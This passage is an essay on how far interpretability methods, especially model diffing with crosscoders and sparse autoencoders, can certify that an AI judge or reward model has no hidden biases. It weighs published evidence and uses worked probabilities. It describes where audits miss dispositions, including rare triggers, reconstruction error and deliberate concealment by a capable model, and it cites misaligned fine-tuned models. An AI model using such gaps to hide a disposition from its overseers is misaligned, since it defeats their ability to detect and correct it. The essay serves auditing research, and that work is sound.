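Even a perfect diff misses whatever the judge and its predecessor have in common. Suppose the 10 percent chance that the judge is bad consists of a 7 percent chance that it acquired a bad disposition in training and a 3 percent chance that it inherited one. Out of 1,000 such judges, an audit that catches every acquired disposition still passes 30 bad judges along with the 900 sound ones, so a clean diff leaves a 3.2 percent chance that the judge is bad. If the audit also misses 26 percent of the acquired dispositions, the chance is 5.1 percent.

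For some judges, 3 percent may be far too low. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers much more often than people did. If the developer had fine-tuned her judge from one of these, the judge could have inherited the bias, and comparing the two models would not show it.

The best reply is that a diff is not meant to test the predecessor, which the developer can do separately. She can measure the predecessor's biases by prompting it to grade pairs of answers that differ in one trait. If this rules out two thirds of the inherited dispositions, a perfect diff would leave 10 bad judges among 910, or 1.1 percent. But such pairs reveal only biases that somebody thought to test, which is the limitation that led her to try a diff. The reply is also weaker for a reward model, whose predecessor has no scoring head to test.

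She could also compare her judge with one from a different family, using a method like Jiralerspong and Bricken's for models with different architectures. This might reveal a preference that her judge shares with its own predecessor, such as one for "Freedom" over "Love". But the list of differences would be much longer, and most of them would be harmless. And if similar human raters had taught both families to favor flattery, the comparison would still miss that bias.

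### Acquired dispositions that a diff can miss

The judge may use an old latent more strongly, as the misaligned versions of GPT-4o did. The ranking by activation shift can catch this, but the developer has to decide how many of the top shifts to investigate. She will miss less if she investigates more of them, but among hundreds of shifts, some will look bad even in a sound judge.

A disposition can also be in the reconstruction error. Over full responses, the error in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the latents did. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. A real judge's activations may be easier or harder to decompose than that data,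 and we have no list of true features to check against.

Sometimes a disposition is represented by several latents in the dictionary together, and by no single one. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separate method to find a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic, and compared it with all 131,072 latents in their crosscoder. The closest had a cosine similarity of 0.38, so it accounted for only about 14 percent of the direction's squared length. Someone searching for a "sycophancy" latent might have found nothing convincing. Yet when the researchers steered Qwen with a combination of the closest shared latents, it became sycophantic in much the same way.

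To find out how much the error matters, the developer can have the judge score a large set of varied answers twice, once from its real activations and once from the dictionary's reconstruction of them. If the two sets of scores are nearly the same, whatever the dictionary leaves out has little effect on how the judge scores those answers. If they differ a lot, a list of latents with no alarming features does little to explain the judge's scores. She can also subtract one model's activations from the other's, which requires no dictionary.

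The diff may also show nothing alarming because none of her test texts trigger the disposition. Suppose a judge overrates answers only when they cite one particular company's research, and such citations appear in one grading prompt out of 10,000. If she runs 5,000 prompts, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one contains the trigger, and a single case would hardly change an average. Narrow training can leave a trace even on unrelated text, but the trace weakens when the training data is varied, as a judge's usually is. She can improve her chances of including the trigger by having a language model write prompts on many unusual subjects.

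The disposition may also be in a part of the model that the developer didn't examine. Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed the upper layers, which a middle-layer crosscoder doesn't describe. They also left relatively unexplored the latents specific to the earlier model, which could reveal a habit that training suppressed, such as marking down unsupported claims. In a reward model, the disposition may be in the scoring head. The audit described earlier checks all of these places.

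But each extra check can also raise a false alarm. Suppose she reads three lists at each of three layers, and each list has an independent 5 percent chance of looking alarming in a sound judge. Then 37 percent of sound judges will have at least one alarming list. The extra lists are still worth reading if they catch enough additional bad judges, and steering can clear many of the sound ones that were flagged. With a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 37 percent, a clean diff would lower her probability that the judge is bad from 10 percent to 3.4 percent.

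Finally, the developer may see the right latent and misunderstand it. A reviewer looking for flattery would probably have skipped Dupre la Tour and Mossing's "provocative" latent, despite its effect on undesirable validation. With a judge, the developer can avoid relying on labels by steering with every latent on her lists and recording the change in score. For 1,000 latents and 200 answers, this takes 200,000 scores, fewer than Norman and colleagues collected for their study. This test would still miss a bias that appears only when two latents are active together.

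A sufficiently capable model might also conceal a disposition deliberately, which would make a clean diff weaker evidence still.

### The case for relying on internals

People who work on interpretability disagree about whether examining a model's internals can ever justify confidence that it is safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He says that developers can discover a jailbreak only by coming across it in practice, and that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. The corresponding hope for a judge is that a developer could inspect everything that affects its score instead of testing for each bias separately.

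The experiments on fine-tuned models give this hope some support. Training ordinarily rewards a judge for its verdicts, not for having activations that look harmless, so any trace of a new disposition is a by-product that nobody tried to remove. These traces can be strong enough to detect even when the model is processing text unrelated to the training. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent rose before the answers became misaligned, and Wang and colleagues propose using such latents as an early-warning system. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a difference they hadn't expected, the copyright latent in GPT-OSS.

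A commenter on a more sceptical essay adds that developers may not need a complete description of the model. A rough measurement may be enough if they only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. The developer could likewise track a few latents for flattery and manipulation while she trains her judge, and stop if they rise. This is much easier than describing the whole model, but it covers only the problems she chose to track.

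Another commenter responds to the worry about the unexplained part of a model. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of the model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. SARM, the reward model by Zhang and colleagues, comes close to this idea. It computes the reward only from the latents in its dictionary, so anything the dictionary fails to reproduce can't directly influence the score.

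One participant in the same discussion objects that, as far as he knows, no explanation has covered more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A second objection there is that a reconstruction can carry information nobody has understood, in the exact strengths of the latents or in latents that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. SARM has this problem, since a latent labelled "ethical considerations" may also respond to something else that happens to raise the score.

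### The case against

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, answers Amodei. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to hold the view he criticizes. He is mainly concerned with deception in future systems far more capable than people, and he doubts that any current approach will make those highly reliable. Several of his reasons apply just as well to a biased judge:

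- Sparse autoencoders have errors and often miss things, and researchers can misinterpret the latents they do find.
- Nobody knows what is really going on inside the model, so there is no direct way to measure how much a method has explained.
- Models seem to have some clean structure and a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure.
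- It is very hard to prove that something is absent, because one can't tell whether one has merely overlooked it.

He therefore thinks interpretability may be able to show that a model is misaligned, but that we learn little if it finds no misalignment. By the formula for a clean diff, his view implies a high miss rate.

Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show at 95 percent confidence that a method detects 99.9 percent of bad models, researchers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. The largest collection of models with planted dispositions described here has 56. Even 3,000 successes would be evidence only about how the method handles dispositions similar to the planted ones.

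The same team's experiments strengthen the sceptical case. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that used new kinds of jailbreak. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, did better than classifiers that used a few sparse-autoencoder latents. Either the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the autoencoder failed to learn it, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Either way, the activations contained information about an important concept that was hard to find in the latents.

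Because of this and similar findings elsewhere, the team put less effort into fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It also doubted that related methods such as crosscoders would transform the field soon. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that sparse autoencoders looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor data, but that simpler methods achieved similar results. They add that sparse autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks.

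A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so a developer can train one for flattery but can't use one to find a bias she hasn't thought of. Smith and colleagues' result suggests that dictionaries lack some important concepts, but it doesn't measure how often a diff misses a change.

Sam Marks, whose team ran the 2025 auditing game with a hidden objective, raises the related objection that even an autoencoder that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not produce better classifiers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the quality of the autoencoders than it seems. He also thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

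Marks attributes only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases in which the available data can't separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model might report what it believes to be correct, or what it thinks the human believes to be correct. A judge trained on human preferences raises the same problem, since scoring good answers highly and scoring answers that please the raters lead to the same verdict on most pairs. Someone in the discussion asks whether this would arise in practice, given that developers could put the same effort into collecting better data. Bharadwaj and colleagues did collect better data for flattery, in the form of extra training pairs. Collecting such data would be harder for a trait that the raters themselves can't distinguish from quality.

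### Using a diff alongside other tests

The sceptics still see value in studying internals. In a post from late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore wants to investigate particular cases of bad behaviour, and describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It considers model diffing promising for directing attention to what changed. It also calls a failure to make a model misbehave "a good sign", so it accepts that a clean result can provide some reassurance.

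Nanda proposes combining several imperfect methods, and repeats this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The value of combining them depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose a behavioural test and a diff each miss half of the bad judges and never raise a false alarm. If their misses are independent, a bad judge passes both a quarter of the time, so when a judge passes both, the developer's estimate that it is bad falls from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. If both miss exactly the same judges, the second method adds nothing, and her estimate stays at the 5.3 percent she reached after the first.

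There is some reason to expect a diff and her behavioural tests to make different mistakes, because a diff doesn't require her to write a test for each bias in advance. But if the diff depends on her test prompts, and she wrote those with the same biases in mind as her behavioural tests, both could easily miss the same thing.

Other checks don't require looking at activations. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to interpretability in his team's auditing game. The developer could search her preference pairs for answers that praise the reader and count how often the raters chose them. If her judge reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, she can also read the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini for wrong answers, some of the models wrote in their reasoning about taking on a "bad boy" persona. Among techniques that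 do use a model's internals, simple ones can also do as well as complex ones. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering was more effective than more complex methods.

A clean diff also applies only to the version of the judge that the developer examined. One commenter on Nanda's essay worries that old interpretations will quickly go out of date if models keep learning after release. Someone replied that this should happen only if the later training uses a sizeable share of the total computation, and that researchers could then retrain the dictionary. An old dictionary may well still fit a judge after a small update, but a few hundred new preference pairs could teach the judge a new bias, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison.

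### The disagreement about the miss rate

Both sides accept that a diff can turn up a real problem, and that the developer should take a latent seriously if steering with it changes the scores. They disagree about how often a diff misses dispositions that nobody planted or named. If it catches 90 percent of them, a clean result lowers the developer's probability that the judge has one from 10 percent to 1.1 percent, and she could reasonably rely on that result. If it catches 20 percent, the probability falls only to 8.2 percent. The audit was then hardly worth running for reassurance, though the chance of finding something might still have justified it.

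The published experiments can't settle how much a diff with no alarming features tells us. The encouraging results come mostly from behaviours that researchers had planted or already knew about. The negative results on autoencoders also come from a known concept, harmful intent, and from synthetic features. The developer could get a better estimate for judges by planting biases in copies of her own judge, but it would cover only the biases somebody thought to plant.

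One way to estimate the detection rate for unplanned dispositions is to save the results of every diff and compare them with biases discovered later. Suppose users' complaints and further tests reveal eight biases in judges that had already been diffed, and the diffs had flagged two of them. The estimated detection rate would be 25 percent, with a wide margin of error. This could be too optimistic, because the biases people eventually notice may also be the easiest to see in the activations. Nobody appears to have published such a count.
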